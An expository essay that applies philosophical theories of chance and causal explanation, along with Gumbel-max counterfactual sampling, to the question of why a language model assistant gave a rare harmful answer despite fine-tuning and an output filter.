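Railton's example is the decay of a uranium-238 nucleus. These nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average, so a given one has about a 1 in 6.5 billion chance of decaying in the next year. According to classical physics, the particle that escapes has too little energy to do so. Quantum theory gives it a small probability of passing through the barrier around the nucleus, and physicists can calculate that probability. The explanation shows how the decay was possible and how probable it was, then adds that it happened. In Railton's view, asking for more would be a mistake, because a chance event has no sufficient reason for turning out one way rather than another.

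A developer can follow the same steps. The network's parameters and the sampling rule assign a probability to every possible answer to every input. Given this input, the probability of a harmful answer was one in a million, and the sampler drew a harmful answer. The theory of the mechanism is the hardest part to supply. Railton was dissatisfied with the explanation that the weather turned bad because air pressure fell, unless it included how falling pressure changes the weather. A developer can get the probabilities by running the network, but that doesn't explain how the training and the input's wording produced them.

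Woodward accepts that facts like these explain the probability of the decay, but denies that they explain the decay itself. For Woodward, explaining something means identifying what it depends on, so that we can tell how it would have differed if those things had been different. The probability of escape depends on the height of the barrier and the energy of the particle. But whether the nucleus decayed doesn't depend on the probability in this way, because it could still have decayed or not if the probability had been higher or lower.

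A defender of Railton might reply that if the probability had been different, the nucleus at least *might* not have decayed. Woodward answers that this condition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose an atom decays in Los Angeles on a day when it is sunny in Shanghai. If it hadn't been sunny in Shanghai, the atom might not have decayed, but the sunshine doesn't explain the decay.

Both sides have used the example of paresis, a brain disease that sometimes follows untreated syphilis. In the philosophers' version, a quarter of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis and nobody else does. If Jones has untreated syphilis and develops paresis, the syphilis seems to explain it, even though he had only a 25% chance of developing it. Salmon took such cases to show that an event can be explained even when it was improbable. Mellor replied that the syphilis helps to explain the paresis only in the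 weaker sense, by raising its probability.

Woodward agrees that the syphilis explains Jones's paresis, because Jones would not have developed paresis without it. This explanation does not depend on the 25% probability that untreated syphilis leads to paresis, and it would hold even if nobody knew that probability. Smith also has untreated syphilis but does not develop paresis. That outcome had a probability of 75%, yet nobody would say that the syphilis explains it.

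Few facts about a language model are necessary for a harmful answer in the way that syphilis is necessary for paresis, because the softmax gives almost any answer some probability after any prompt. Woodward considers a variant in which another cause gives Jones a 10% chance of paresis and syphilis raises it to 35%. We then can't say that syphilis caused Jones's paresis, because the other cause may have produced it. The same problem applies to the odd phrase that made a harmful answer to the request a hundred times more likely, since the model might have given one without it.

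Some sampler settings do fit the pattern. Suppose an engineer switched off top-p truncation, which would have discarded one of the tokens in the harmful answer. The model could not have produced that answer with truncation on, so by Woodward's standard the engineer's change explains why the answer could appear, even if it remained improbable.

Woodward's argument also applies to frequencies. A risk of one in a million explains why the assistant would probably give about ten harmful answers in March, but not why it actually gave ten. This standard is stricter than most statisticians would use in conversation. Woodward's disagreement with Railton has little effect on what a developer should report, since both would want the probability, the facts it depends on and a statement that the event occurred. They disagree about whether these explain the output or only its risk.

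### Which probability belongs to a single case?

All these views need a probability for the single case, but in most fields it is unclear what that probability is. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference-class problem. In Hempel's example, Jones has caught the malaria parasite, and 90% of people who catch it become ill. But Jones also has one copy of the sickle-cell gene, and 95% of people with one copy do not become ill. Both statistics are true, but they would explain opposite outcomes.

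Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Hempel's related rule for explanations is that nothing we know about the case may place it in a narrower class with a different probability. This makes an explanation depend on what people know at the time. Railton instead required that the law be true. If uranium-238 nuclei turned out to come in two types with different decay rates, the law giving them all the same rate would have been false all along, even if it predicted the average correctly.

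This problem is easier to handle for language models because the network computes its probabilities from the exact input. Facts about the user or the subject make no difference unless they are in the input. By Railton's standard, if one in a million is only the average chance of a harmful answer across sensitive requests to the assistant, it would be false to say that every such request has that chance.

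The developer still has to decide which outputs to count as harmful and estimate their combined probability by sampling. The probability also changes as the model writes. The figures in this table are invented for the newspaper's case.

| Facts taken as given | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| A sensitive request, picked at random | 1 in a million |
| A request on the same subject | 1 in 200,000 |
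| The exact input | 1 in a million |
| The exact input and a first sentence that agrees to help | 1 in 20 |

If harmful answers to this request always begin by agreeing to help, and 1 in 20 answers that begin this way are harmful, then an overall probability of one in a million means that the probability of such a beginning was about 1 in 50,000. Most of the improbability is then in the first sentence. Railton's explanations can be chained in this way, because each chance event, once it has occurred, is a fixed fact in the explanation of the next.

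### Why this answer and not a refusal?

Lewis (1986) proposed in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. A good explanation doesn't have to show that the event was probable, and it shouldn't if the event was improbable. But people often ask why one thing happened rather than another, and answering that requires a fact that would have been missing from the history of the alternative. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His fondness for places with good philosophy and plenty of trains also helped cause the visit, but it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than the other cities, because it would equally have helped cause a visit to them.

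Lewis argued that chance events can have explanations. We can describe what led up to a chance event, but we can't say why it occurred rather than its alternative, because the same history could have led to either. *The Explanation of Chance Events* objects that even a chance event with a substantial explanation may, in one sense, happen for no reason.

The training data, the fine-tuning, the user's wording and the temperature all help explain why the model gave a harmful answer. None of them explains why it gave that answer rather than a refusal, because all of them would have been the same if it had refused. The wording may still explain why the risk of a harmful answer was 1 in a million rather than 1 in 100 million.

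This assumes that the history up to the draw was compatible with both answers. In a language model, that history includes noise from a random number generator, which would have been different if the model had refused.

### Is a draw from a random number generator chance?

Because the usual kind of random number generator is deterministic, it is unclear whether the harmful answer had a one-in-a-million chance or was certain once the seed was set.

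Railton would say that the output had no such chance, because the probabilities in his explanations have to come from processes that are themselves indeterministic. In his view, chance can't explain the outcomes of a process that only looks random because nobody knows or controls its starting conditions. Emery (2012), in *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation*, attributes a similar restriction to Lewis and to Jonathan Schaffer, who held that there is real chance only if the basic laws of nature are indeterministic. Under deterministic laws, the past settles the future. Barry Loewer, Carl Hoefer and Luke Glynn have argued that chance and determinism are compatible, though Emery points out that they start from disputed theories of what chance is.

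Emery defends the same conclusion by considering the role chances play in science. A physicist called Sally sends silver atoms through magnets that deflect each atom up or down, and most go up. Suppose that a feature Sally can't detect determines which way each atom goes. On Sally's theory, the next atom would still very probably go up. Emery argues that chances are the probabilities that explain frequencies, whether or not the basic laws are deterministic. Under deterministic laws, such a chance is an objective measure over a class of alternative possibilities.

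For a language model, we can say exactly what the possibilities are. A random number generator with a 64-bit seed has about 18 billion billion possible seeds. If the request has a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful answer, about 18 trillion of those seeds produce one. That proportion is a fact about the program and doesn't depend on what anyone knows. If Emery is right, the proportion also explains why repeated runs with fresh seeds produce a harmful answer about one time in a million. Woodward objects that defining chance by its power to explain frequencies assumes what is in dispute.

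The one-in-a-million figure still doesn't account for the seed. *The Applicability Problem for Chance Explanation* notes that influential theories of chance explanation imply that our beliefs about an event's chance should determine how confident we are that it will happen. One in a million is the right degree of confidence only for someone who doesn't know the seed, because someone who knew it and ran the program in advance should have been certain of the harmful answer.

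Citing the seed also answers the contrastive question of why the assistant gave a harmful answer rather than a refusal. This explanation meets Hempel's standard, because the seed and the other inputs made the answer certain, and Woodward's, because almost any other seed would have led to a harmless answer. But it is a poor explanation for most purposes. Lewis says an explanation can be faulty because it gives correct information of a kind that the listener doesn't want. A seed has no general connection with harm, and the same seed would probably have led to a harmless answer if the user had changed a word, so knowing the seed doesn't help a regulator estimate next month's risk.

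A developer may not be able to give even that explanation, because server load also affects the answer on an ordinary public service. The computation is still deterministic, but its result depends on more than the seed and the input. To replay the harmful answer reliably, the developer also needs the same version of the model and a serving mode built for exact repetition.

Without the seed, the developer can usually still closely estimate the token probabilities, because rounding changes them only slightly. This gives the probability of the answer but not the random draw that produced it. The developer may also be unable to trace where the seed came from, because some systems take seeds from physical events such as the timing of signals inside the machine. Whether those events are chance in Railton's sense depends on the basic laws of physics, and Emery notes that these laws are deterministic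 under some interpretations of quantum mechanics but not others.

### Does the number of requests explain this output?

The developer might instead point out that the assistant handles 10 million requests a month, which makes at least one harmful answer almost certain. By Hempel's standard, the number of requests is therefore part of a good explanation of why some user received a harmful answer. But it did not affect this particular user's chance of receiving one, which was one in a million, because each answer is sampled independently.

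*The inverse gambler's fallacy* (Hacking, 1987) named a mistake that comes from confusing these two facts. A gambler enters a casino, sees someone roll a double six and concludes that the players must have been rolling for a long time. A long session makes a double six more likely at some point, but it doesn't make one more likely on the roll the gambler happens to see.

Hacking made this charge against a theory of the physicist John Wheeler, in which the universe oscillates through a long series of universes. Some people appeal to many universes to explain why the constants of nature in ours permit life. *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?* recounts how Roger White later extended the charge to every form of this argument. Many universes make it more probable that *some* universe permits life, but not that *this* one does. White objects that the argument replaces the specific fact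 we know, that this universe permits life, with the weaker fact that some universe does.

Conscience and Consciousness' *Why the Multiverse Can't Explain Fine-Tuning* (2022) illustrates the point with Jane, who was conceived through IVF. Her doctor rolled dice to decide whether to fertilize the egg and got five sixes, which has a chance of 1 in 7,776. Jane might suppose that many other doctors were rolling dice too, mostly without success, but their rolls would not have made her doctor any more likely to roll five sixes.

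Not everyone accepts that the argument for many universes makes this mistake. *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'* (2005) agrees that the gambler reasons badly but denies that the two cases are alike. *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument* (Friederich, 2018) examines two similar problems in which the parallel reasoning at first seems acceptable. Defenders of the argument often point to how we got the evidence, since nobody could have observed a universe without life. If the casino phones the gambler only when someone rolls a double six, the gambler can reasonably treat the call as evidence of many rolls, because a longer session makes a call more likely.

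How the evidence arrives also matters for the harmful answer. If the newspaper would have reported any harmful answer it learned of, the number of requests helps explain why it had a story to print. But the user sent one request and would have seen the answer whatever it was, so the other 10 million requests don't help explain why the user saw a harmful one, just as the other doctors are irrelevant for Jane.

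White's argument about universes concerns inferring many unseen attempts from an improbable event. The developer doesn't need to make that inference, because the requests are in the logs. But White's distinction also applies here, since explaining why some request got a harmful answer is different from explaining why this particular one did.

If a user sends the same request 1,000 times and gets a harmful answer on the 640th attempt, the number of attempts helps explain why the user eventually got one, but not why it came on that attempt.

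## What part does a mitigation play in a harmful output that it made less likely?

The assistant that gave the harmful answer in the newspaper's case had two mitigations, and both had made such answers less likely. An account of what caused the answer has to mention them, but listing them alongside the odd phrase in the request, as if they had also helped cause it, would mislead readers.

Humphreys, in *Scientific Explanation*, proposes a form of words that keeps the two kinds of factor apart. Untreated bubonic plague kills 50 to 90% of the people who catch it, and antibiotics such as tetracycline cut that to between 5 and 10%. Albert catches plague, takes tetracycline and dies. It would be absurd to say that he died because of the plague and the tetracycline. He died because of the plague, despite the tetracycline. The general form is:

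The event occurred because of [contributing causes], despite [counteracting causes].

A contributing cause raised the chance of the event, and a counteracting cause lowered it. For the newspaper's case, the developer might write, "Despite the fine-tuning and the filter, the assistant gave this user a harmful answer because the request contained an unusual phrase and the model had learned the dangerous material in training."

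Humphreys requires an explanation to list at least one contributing cause after "because". Counteracting causes show what the contributing causes had to overcome, but he doesn't count them as part of the explanation itself. On this view, a developer who says only that a harmful answer got past two safeguards has named things that made the answer less likely but hasn't explained why it occurred.

The form also leaves out the probability, though Railton thought the probability was essential. Humphreys argues that the true probability of a single case depends on every relevant factor, however small. A smoker's chance of lung cancer depends very slightly on cosmic rays from Alpha Centauri and on particles from a smokestack in Oregon, so an explanation that states this chance will be false if it ignores either. "He got cancer because he smoked" is true whatever it leaves out. Likewise, a developer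 who has shown that the odd phrase raises the risk can name it as a cause before anyone has measured the risk exactly. Humphreys adds that once we have named all the causes, only a value of "sheer chance" remains, and "chance alone explains nothing". Philosophers who think an improbable event's chance can explain it would disagree.

A mitigation moves to the "because" list when the question is about a quantity. In another of Humphreys's examples, a heater alone would warm a room by 10°C and an air conditioner alone would cool it by 5°C. With both running, the room warmed because of the heater and despite the air conditioner, but it warmed by exactly 5°C because of both. Similarly, the assistant's risk is 1 in a million partly because of the fine-tuning and the filter, although the newspaper's answer occurred despite them.

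### The plants that survived the weedkiller

Salmon would put the factors that raised an event's probability and those that lowered it in a single list, because he counts any fact that affects the probability. He calls a rise in probability only a frequent by-product. Fine-tuning that cut the risk of the harmful answer would therefore belong in the explanation as much as the odd phrase that raised it.

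Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, objects with an example from her garden. She sprays some poison oak with a defoliant that kills 90% of the plants it touches. The spraying explains why the dead plants died but not why the others survived, even though it greatly changed their chance of surviving.

An example of Salmon's seems to support the looser rule. Someone randomly picks either a piece of polonium or a piece of uranium and puts it in front of a Geiger counter. The polonium has a 90% chance of producing a certain large number of clicks and the uranium 10%, so before the pick the chance is 50%. If the uranium is picked and produces that many clicks, it caused them, although picking it cut their probability from 50% to 10%. Cartwright replies that the probability fell only because picking the uranium meant leaving out the polonium. If we hold the polonium fixed,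 whether present or absent, adding uranium makes the clicks more likely. Her rule is that C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every situation where all the other causes of E are held fixed, and by this rule the defoliant is not a cause of survival.

The rule matters in practice because developers often apply mitigations where they expect harmful outputs. Suppose a safety instruction is active only for some high-risk customers, who send a million requests a month, and it cuts their rate of harmful answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. Other customers send 9 million requests without the instruction, and their rate is 1 in a million. The logs will show 20 harmful answers per million requests with the instruction and one per million without it. The instruction would make harmful answers rarer within each group of customers, but comparing these two rates makes it look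 dangerous. Cartwright uses the same pattern, known as Simpson's paradox, to show how smoking could seem harmless to the heart in a population where most smokers also exercise.

If fine-tuning made a harmful answer to the newspaper's request less likely, then by Cartwright's rule it doesn't explain that answer. It may still explain what kinds of harmful answer remain. A defoliant that spares only resistant plants explains why nearly all the plants left in the garden are resistant, though not why any particular plant is. Similarly, if fine-tuning corrects only the bad answers a model produces during training, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, the bad answers that remain would be mostly unusual ones.

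### Causes that lower the chance of their effects

So far, we have said that an output occurred "despite" a factor that made it less likely and "because of" one that made it more likely. Many theories of causation likewise assume that causes raise the probability of their effects. Suppes, in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, defines a prima facie cause as an earlier event that makes a later one more probable. Salmon, in *Probabilistic Causality*, collects several cases that seem to be counterexamples.

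In an example from the philosopher Deborah Rosen, a golfer's shot hits a tree branch near the green and bounces into the hole. A ball that hits a branch is less likely to go in than the golfer's average shot, yet this one went in because it hit the branch. Germund Hesslow gives another example. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot, but so can pregnancy, which the pills prevent. Taking them might therefore lower a woman's overall risk of thrombosis and still cause the clot she gets.

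The case that most resembles a failed mitigation comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Sherlock Holmes is standing at the foot of a cliff, and Moriarty is at the top, about to push a boulder that will almost certainly kill Holmes. Watson gets to the boulder first and pushes it, trying to make it miss. His aim is poor, and the boulder kills Holmes. Watson's push caused Holmes's death, even though it had made that death less likely.

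Rosen defended the rule by asking for more detail. Given the exact angle and force with which the ball hit the branch, it may have been quite likely to go in. Good filled in the steps between Watson's push and the death, so that each step made the next more likely. Salmon doubted that either method always works and invented an atom as a counterexample. From energy level 4, the atom drops to level 3 with a probability of 3/4 and to level 2 with a probability of 1/4. It then drops to level 1 with a probability of 3/4 from level 3, but only 1/4 from level 2. Its overall probability of passing through level 1 is 10/16, which falls to 4/16 once it reaches level 2. If the atom goes from 4 to 2 to 1, it reached level 1 through level 2, even though reaching level 2 made level 1 less likely. No further detail would change the probabilities, and there are no smaller steps to fill in.

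A language model is like Salmon's atom in that nothing comes between one token and the next, and the text so far already fixes the probabilities of the next token. An opening sentence can make a harmful answer less likely and still be part of how the model came to give one.

### Separating the routes

Christopher Hitchcock distinguishes between net and component effects. *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn, 2016) lists this distinction among the notions that causal models can define. A net effect combines every route from a cause to an outcome, and a component effect follows a single route. In an example with invented figures, a woman's risk of thrombosis is 1 in 10,000 if she is neither pregnant nor on the birth control pill, 3 in 10,000 if she is on the pill, and 20 in 10,000 if she is pregnant. The average risk for women not on the pill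 is 10.5 in 10,000 if half of them become pregnant. The pill's net effect is then to cut the risk from 10.5 to 3 in 10,000. Its component effect through the blood, with pregnancy held fixed, is to triple the risk from 1 to 3 in 10,000.

Fenton-Glynn's method for single events also holds some facts fixed. In his main example, Don Corleone orders Sonny to shoot a police chief, and Don Barzini separately orders Turk, a perfect shot, to do the same. Sonny arrives first and kills the chief, so Turk never fires. The death doesn't depend on Corleone's order in the simple sense, because without it Turk would have killed the chief. But if we hold fixed that Turk didn't fire, the death does depend on Corleone's order. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl use this test to count the order as a cause. They also require an unbroken chain of events from cause to effect, which rules out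 Barzini's order.

Fenton-Glynn extends the test to chance by asking whether the order raises the probability of death once we hold such facts fixed. Suppose Sonny is a poor shot, and the police would rush the chief to safety if Sonny missed. Corleone's order then lowers the chief's overall chance of being killed, because it replaces Turk with a worse gunman. The order still counts as a cause of the death, because it raised the chance of death given that Turk didn't fire. *Actual Causation by Probabilistic Active Paths* (2022) also extends Halpern and Pearl's approach, by allowing an intervention to set a probability distribution instead of a single value, which is close to what fine-tuning does to a model.

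Suppose a developer's fine-tuning teaches the assistant to open its answers to risky questions with a safety warning. Harmful answers become much rarer, but occasionally the warning itself names two household products that give off a poisonous gas when mixed, which is exactly what the person asking wanted to find out. The fine-tuning's net effect is to reduce harm, but its component effect through the warnings is to add some. If the warning is the harmful part of an answer, the fine-tuning was a contributing cause of that harmful part.

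It is disputed whether that answer also occurred "despite" the fine-tuning. The philosopher Helen Beebee, quoted in Futility Closet (2022), describes a version of the golf case in which a squirrel kicks the ball away from the hole, but it bounces off a branch and goes in. Some philosophers say the kick caused the hole-in-one, others say the ball went in despite the kick, and others accept both. In the assistant's case, accepting both gives the most useful report. The developer should keep the fine-tuning, because harm would be more common without it, but should change how the model writes warnings.

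A mitigation's contribution also depends on what it is compared with. Fenton-Glynn describes a patient who recovers after two doses of a medicine but needed only one. Giving two doses rather than none caused the recovery, but giving two rather than one didn't. The assistant's filter stops 90% of harmful answers. Suppose the developer had rejected a stricter filter that stops 99%, because it blocked too much harmless work. The chosen filter made the newspaper's case less likely than it would have been with no filter, but ten times more likely than with the stricter one, and it is fair to say that the answer reached the user because the developer chose the weaker filter.

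### Mitigations that make some requests riskier

A mitigation can also backfire without opening a new route, by lowering the average risk while raising the query risk of some requests. Lowering the temperature can do this because it favors whichever token is already most likely. Across a million requests for which the next token starts either a refusal or a harmful answer, cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk where the refusal was more likely and raises it where the harmful answer was.

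| Requests | Query risk at temperature 1 | Expected harmful answers | Query risk at temperature 0.5 | Expected harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999,990 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 98.8% | 9.9 |

The lower temperature removes about 99% of the harmful answers, but about nine in ten of those that remain come from requests for which it made a harmful answer more likely. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore usually be wrong to say that a remaining harmful answer occurred despite the mitigation.

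In Larsen's tests of four small models, full compliance with harmful requests was lowest at the highest temperature. A developer who turned the temperature down from 1.0 to make those models more consistent would also have made full compliance more common.

Cartwright's rule seems to imply that a factor with mixed effects causes neither harm nor safety, since it doesn't raise the probability of either in every situation. She solves this by describing the circumstances more narrowly. Swallowing an acid can kill, and so can swallowing an alkali, but swallowing both may do nothing, so she makes a separate causal claim for each case. Similarly, lowering the temperature reduces harm where the harmful token is less likely than the alternative and increases it where the harmful token is more likely.

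Changes to a model's parameters can have side effects that are harder to foresee. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) compared texts from two models with the texts that altered versions would have written with the same random noise. They gave each original model the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, mostly unrelated to the alterations. One alteration aimed only to make a model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, and another made a similar change involving koalas. Even these narrow edits changed the continuations by about 10 to 15%, measured by how much editing it takes to turn one text into the other. In another model, training to follow instructions changed a continuation about an Egyptian weightlifter into one about a squash player.

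The Louvre edit was also unreliable on sentences about the Louvre itself. Of 75 sentences that had placed the museum in Paris, only 54.6% placed it in Rome after the edit. None of these tests measured harm, so they do not show how often side effects are dangerous. But they do show that side effects are common, so a developer should estimate the query risk of the exact request with and without the fine-tuning before writing that a harmful output occurred "despite the fine-tuning".

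### Would it have happened anyway?

Suppose the developer does this and finds that the newspaper's request had a risk of 1 in a million with the mitigations and would have had a risk of 1 in 1,000 without them. The user may now ask whether the harmful answer would have occurred without the mitigations. The two figures don't settle this. The risk would have been a thousand times higher, but that doesn't imply that the answer would have occurred, nor does the fact that 1 in 1,000 is still a small risk imply that it almost certainly wouldn't have.

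To see why, call the risk with the mitigations a and the risk without them b. Let J be the probability that the same occasion would turn out harmful both ways. The user wants to know J ÷ a, the share of harmful outcomes with the mitigations that would also have been harmful without them. J can't be larger than a or b. The probability of harm in at least one of the two versions is a + b − J, which can't be more than 1. So

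max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(a, b)

and dividing by a gives

max(0, (a + b − 1) ÷ a) ≤ P(harm without the mitigations, given harm with them) ≤ min(1, b ÷ a)

If a is 1 in a million and b is 1 in 1,000, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1. Out of a billion such occasions, 1,000 turn out harmful with the mitigations and a million without them. The 1,000 could all be among the million, in which case they would all have been harmful without the mitigations too. They could also all be among the other 999 million, in which case none of them would have been harmful without the mitigations.

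The limits are more informative for a factor that raised the risk. If the odd phrase raised the risk of the request from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million, b ÷ a is 0.01, so at least 99% of the harmful answers to that request needed the phrase. If the stricter filter would have cut the risk to 1 in 10 million, it would have stopped at least 90% of the harmful answers that reached users. The limits are also close together when both risks are high. For the ten requests that the lower temperature made riskier, between 90% and 91% of the harmful answers would also have occurred at the old temperature.

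For rare outputs and a mitigation that made them rarer, rates alone can't settle the matter. We need to know how the mitigation works.

### Filters and fine-tuning

An output filter is the easy case, because it acts only after the model has written its answer. If a harmful answer got past the filter, it would also have reached the user without the filter. The filter lowered the chance of harm but made no difference to this output.

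This reasoning assumes that the filter hadn't already changed the exchange. Some systems ask the model to try again after its answer is blocked, and a user whose first request is blocked may reword it. A harmful answer on the second attempt might never have occurred without the filter, although the user might have received a harmful answer on the first.

The role of fine-tuning is harder to determine because fine-tuning changes the probabilities before the sampler draws anything. We have to ask what the sampler would have drawn from the untreated model's probabilities with the same luck. A coupling is an assumption about what "the same luck" means.

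Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues both use a coupling known as the Gumbel-max model. It describes the choice of each token in three steps:

1. Give every token in the vocabulary its own random noise value, which a computer can produce by taking a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculating −log(−log u).
2. Add the noise value to the logarithm of the token's probability.
3. Choose the token with the highest total.

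This procedure picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. To find out what a different model would have produced, we keep the noise values and swap in that model's probabilities.

Consider a single choice between a token that starts a harmful answer and one that starts a refusal. The harmful token has a probability of 0.01 with the fine-tuning and 0.30 without it. With the fine-tuning, the model picks the harmful token if

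log 0.01 + noise(harmful) > log 0.99 + noise(refusal)

which means that the harmful token's noise must exceed the refusal's by more than log(0.99 ÷ 0.01), or about 4.60. Without the fine-tuning, the gap only has to exceed log(0.70 ÷ 0.30), or about 0.85. Any gap above 4.60 is also above 0.85. So if the fine-tuned model drew the harmful token, the untreated model would have drawn it too.

The fine-tuned model draws the refusal when the gap is below 4.60, which has a probability of 0.99. If the gap is also above 0.85, the untreated model would have drawn the harmful token. The probability of a gap between 0.85 and 4.60 is 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29. So when the fine-tuned model draws the refusal, the chance that fine-tuning prevented a harmful token is 0.29 ÷ 0.99, or about 29%. For example, if the noise values are 2.5 for the harmful token and 0.3 for the refusal, the gap is 2.5 − 0.3 = 2.2, and fine-tuning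 prevented the harmful token.

With more than two tokens, the model has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that a different token can replace the original only if its probability rises relative to the original's. In Chatzi and colleagues' example, a model draws token A when A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4. If a change to the model raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the same noise must produce A again.

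### Other ways to hold luck fixed

The sampler doesn't have to work this way. Another standard method lays the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks whichever token a random point lands on. Suppose the same harmful token sits between two different refusals:

| Token | Position with fine-tuning | Position without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
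| Refusal A | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Harmful | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Refusal B | 0.51 to 1 | 0.40 to 1 |

The harmful token again has a probability of 0.01 with the fine-tuning and 0.30 without it. The fine-tuned model draws it only when the point lands between 0.50 and 0.51, where the untreated model would give refusal B. Under this coupling, a harmful token from the fine-tuned model would never have occurred without the fine-tuning. Under Gumbel-max, with the same probabilities, it would always have occurred anyway, because removing the fine-tuning multiplies the harmful token's probability by 30 and neither refusal's by nearly as much. If we instead draw independent noise for the untreated model, the harmful token would have occurred with a probability of 30%.

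The line method would agree with Gumbel-max if the programmer had put the harmful token first on the line. Ravfogel and colleagues prefer Gumbel-max partly because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary order. They also consider samplers that give each option a fixed score, add independent noise of the same kind to every score and choose the highest total. They prove that with more than two options, such a sampler must use Gumbel noise to reproduce the softmax probabilities from the network's scores. Economists and psychologists have long used models of this form to describe people's choices.

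However, the proof assumes that form, and nothing about a language model requires it. Other mechanisms also have counterfactual stability. Chatzi and colleagues cite Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal's argument that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application. Top-k and top-p truncation can also break the guarantee.

Relying on stability also has a further problem. When there are only two possible outcomes, it means assuming that a mitigation which lowers the risk never turns a harmless outcome into a harmful one. That assumption alone sets the probability that the harm would have occurred without the mitigation at 100%. But someone who asks whether a mitigation caused a particular harm is asking whether such a change ever happens, so a developer who uses Gumbel-max to show that a harmful token would have occurred anyway is assuming the conclusion.

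### Why longer answers are harder

Even if everyone accepted Gumbel-max, its guarantee would cover only the choice of each token, not the whole answer. Once the two models choose different tokens, they are continuing different texts, which can change the probabilities of every later token. When Chatzi and colleagues changed the name of a story's heroine but kept the noise the same, the new story followed the old one into its third sentence, then ended happily instead of sadly. If the untreated model had a 1% chance of departing from the original answer at each token, it would reproduce a 200-token answer only about 13% of the time.

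A different text can still be harmful, so the developer has to work out whether the other texts are harmful too. In the earlier example of fine-tuning that teaches the assistant to open with a warning, we can treat the rest of each answer as a single choice between harmful and harmless, using invented figures.

| Model | Opens with a warning | Harmful after a warning | Harmful after a direct opening | Harmful overall |
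|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 20% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned | 99% | 1% | 10% | 1.1% |

Suppose the fine-tuned model opened with a warning and then gave a harmful answer. With the same Gumbel noise, the untreated model would have had about an 80% chance of opening directly. Its risk after a direct opening is 37.5%, well above the fine-tuned model's 1% after a warning, so stability guarantees that its answer would also have been harmful. In the other 20% of cases, it would have kept the warning. Its risk after a warning is only a tenth of the fine-tuned model's, so its answer would have been harmful one time in ten. In total, 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.1, or about 82%, of these harmful answers would also have been harmful without the fine-tuning. The other 18% would have been harmless, even though the fine-tuning cut the overall risk from 30% to 1.1% and made no single request riskier.

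Without the fine-tuning, the model in the newspaper's case might have written a different harmful answer, and the filter might have caught it. Showing that the model would have written something harmful therefore doesn't show that the user would have been harmed.

A real calculation needs the noise behind every token. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step, which takes far less memory than storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary. Saving only the initial seed can fail because each position in the text must get the same noise in both runs. If the developer saved nothing, an algorithm from Ravfogel and colleagues can draw noise values at random from those that would have produced the actual text, then run the other model with them. Repeating this many times would give the share of alternative answers that are harmful, assuming that the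 Gumbel-max model is correct.

### Why no experiment can choose the coupling

More data wouldn't show which coupling is right. Every coupling implies the same two risks, so measuring those risks more precisely wouldn't help, even if a developer ran both versions of the model a billion times on the newspaper's request. The couplings differ only in how they pair one version's outcomes with the other's, and each run produces an outcome from only one version.

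The developer could create pairs by running both versions with the same recorded noise, which would give a definite answer for the sampler the service uses. But the pairing would still depend on how a programmer wrote the sampler. Another sampler with identical probabilities could give the opposite answer, and users could not tell from the assistant's outputs which sampler was in use.

Whether the output would have happened anyway therefore depends partly on the chosen coupling, unless the mitigation only removes outputs or the risks are high enough for the limits to determine the answer. The developer doesn't need to choose a coupling to say that the request's risk would have been 1 in 1,000 without the mitigations.

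## Was the output bad luck or a fault that will recur?

So far, we have supposed that the newspaper's request had a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer past both mitigations. The developer wouldn't know this when the newspaper called. The logs would show about ten harmful answers in 10 million requests, but that average could come from risk spread evenly across all requests or concentrated in a few. If every request carries a one-in-a-million risk, the user was unlucky and the same request would almost certainly get a harmless answer next time. If ten requests a month always get a harmful answer and the rest never do, the assistant has a fault that the same request will trigger again.

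Many real systems probably fall in between. Suppose that 2 requests in a million have a query risk of 45% and the rest have a query risk of 1 in 10 million, counting only harmful answers that get past the filter.

| Requests per month | Query risk | Expected harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45% | 9 |
| 9,999,980 | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The average risk is still one in a million, but 20 requests produce about 90% of the harmful answers.

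### Why a request that failed is probably a risky one

In this traffic, 2 in a million requests are risky. A risky request is 4.5 million times as likely as an ordinary one to get a harmful answer, so a request that got a harmful answer has a 90% chance of being risky.

The same reasoning works for any spread of risk. Let f(p) be the share of requests with query risk p, and let E stand for the average over all requests. The share of requests that have query risk p and also fail is f(p) × p. The share that fail overall is E[p], so

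share of failing requests with query risk p = f(p) × p ÷ E[p]

To get the average query risk of the failing requests, we multiply each p by this share and add up the results:

expected query risk of a failing request = [the sum of f(p) × p² over all p] ÷ E[p] = E[p²] ÷ E[p]

In the example, E[p²] is 0.000002 × 0.45², or about 0.0000004, because the ordinary requests add almost nothing. Dividing this by the average risk of 0.000001 gives about 0.4. If a developer sends the failing request again, the chance of another harmful answer is therefore about 40%, compared with an average of one in a million across all requests.

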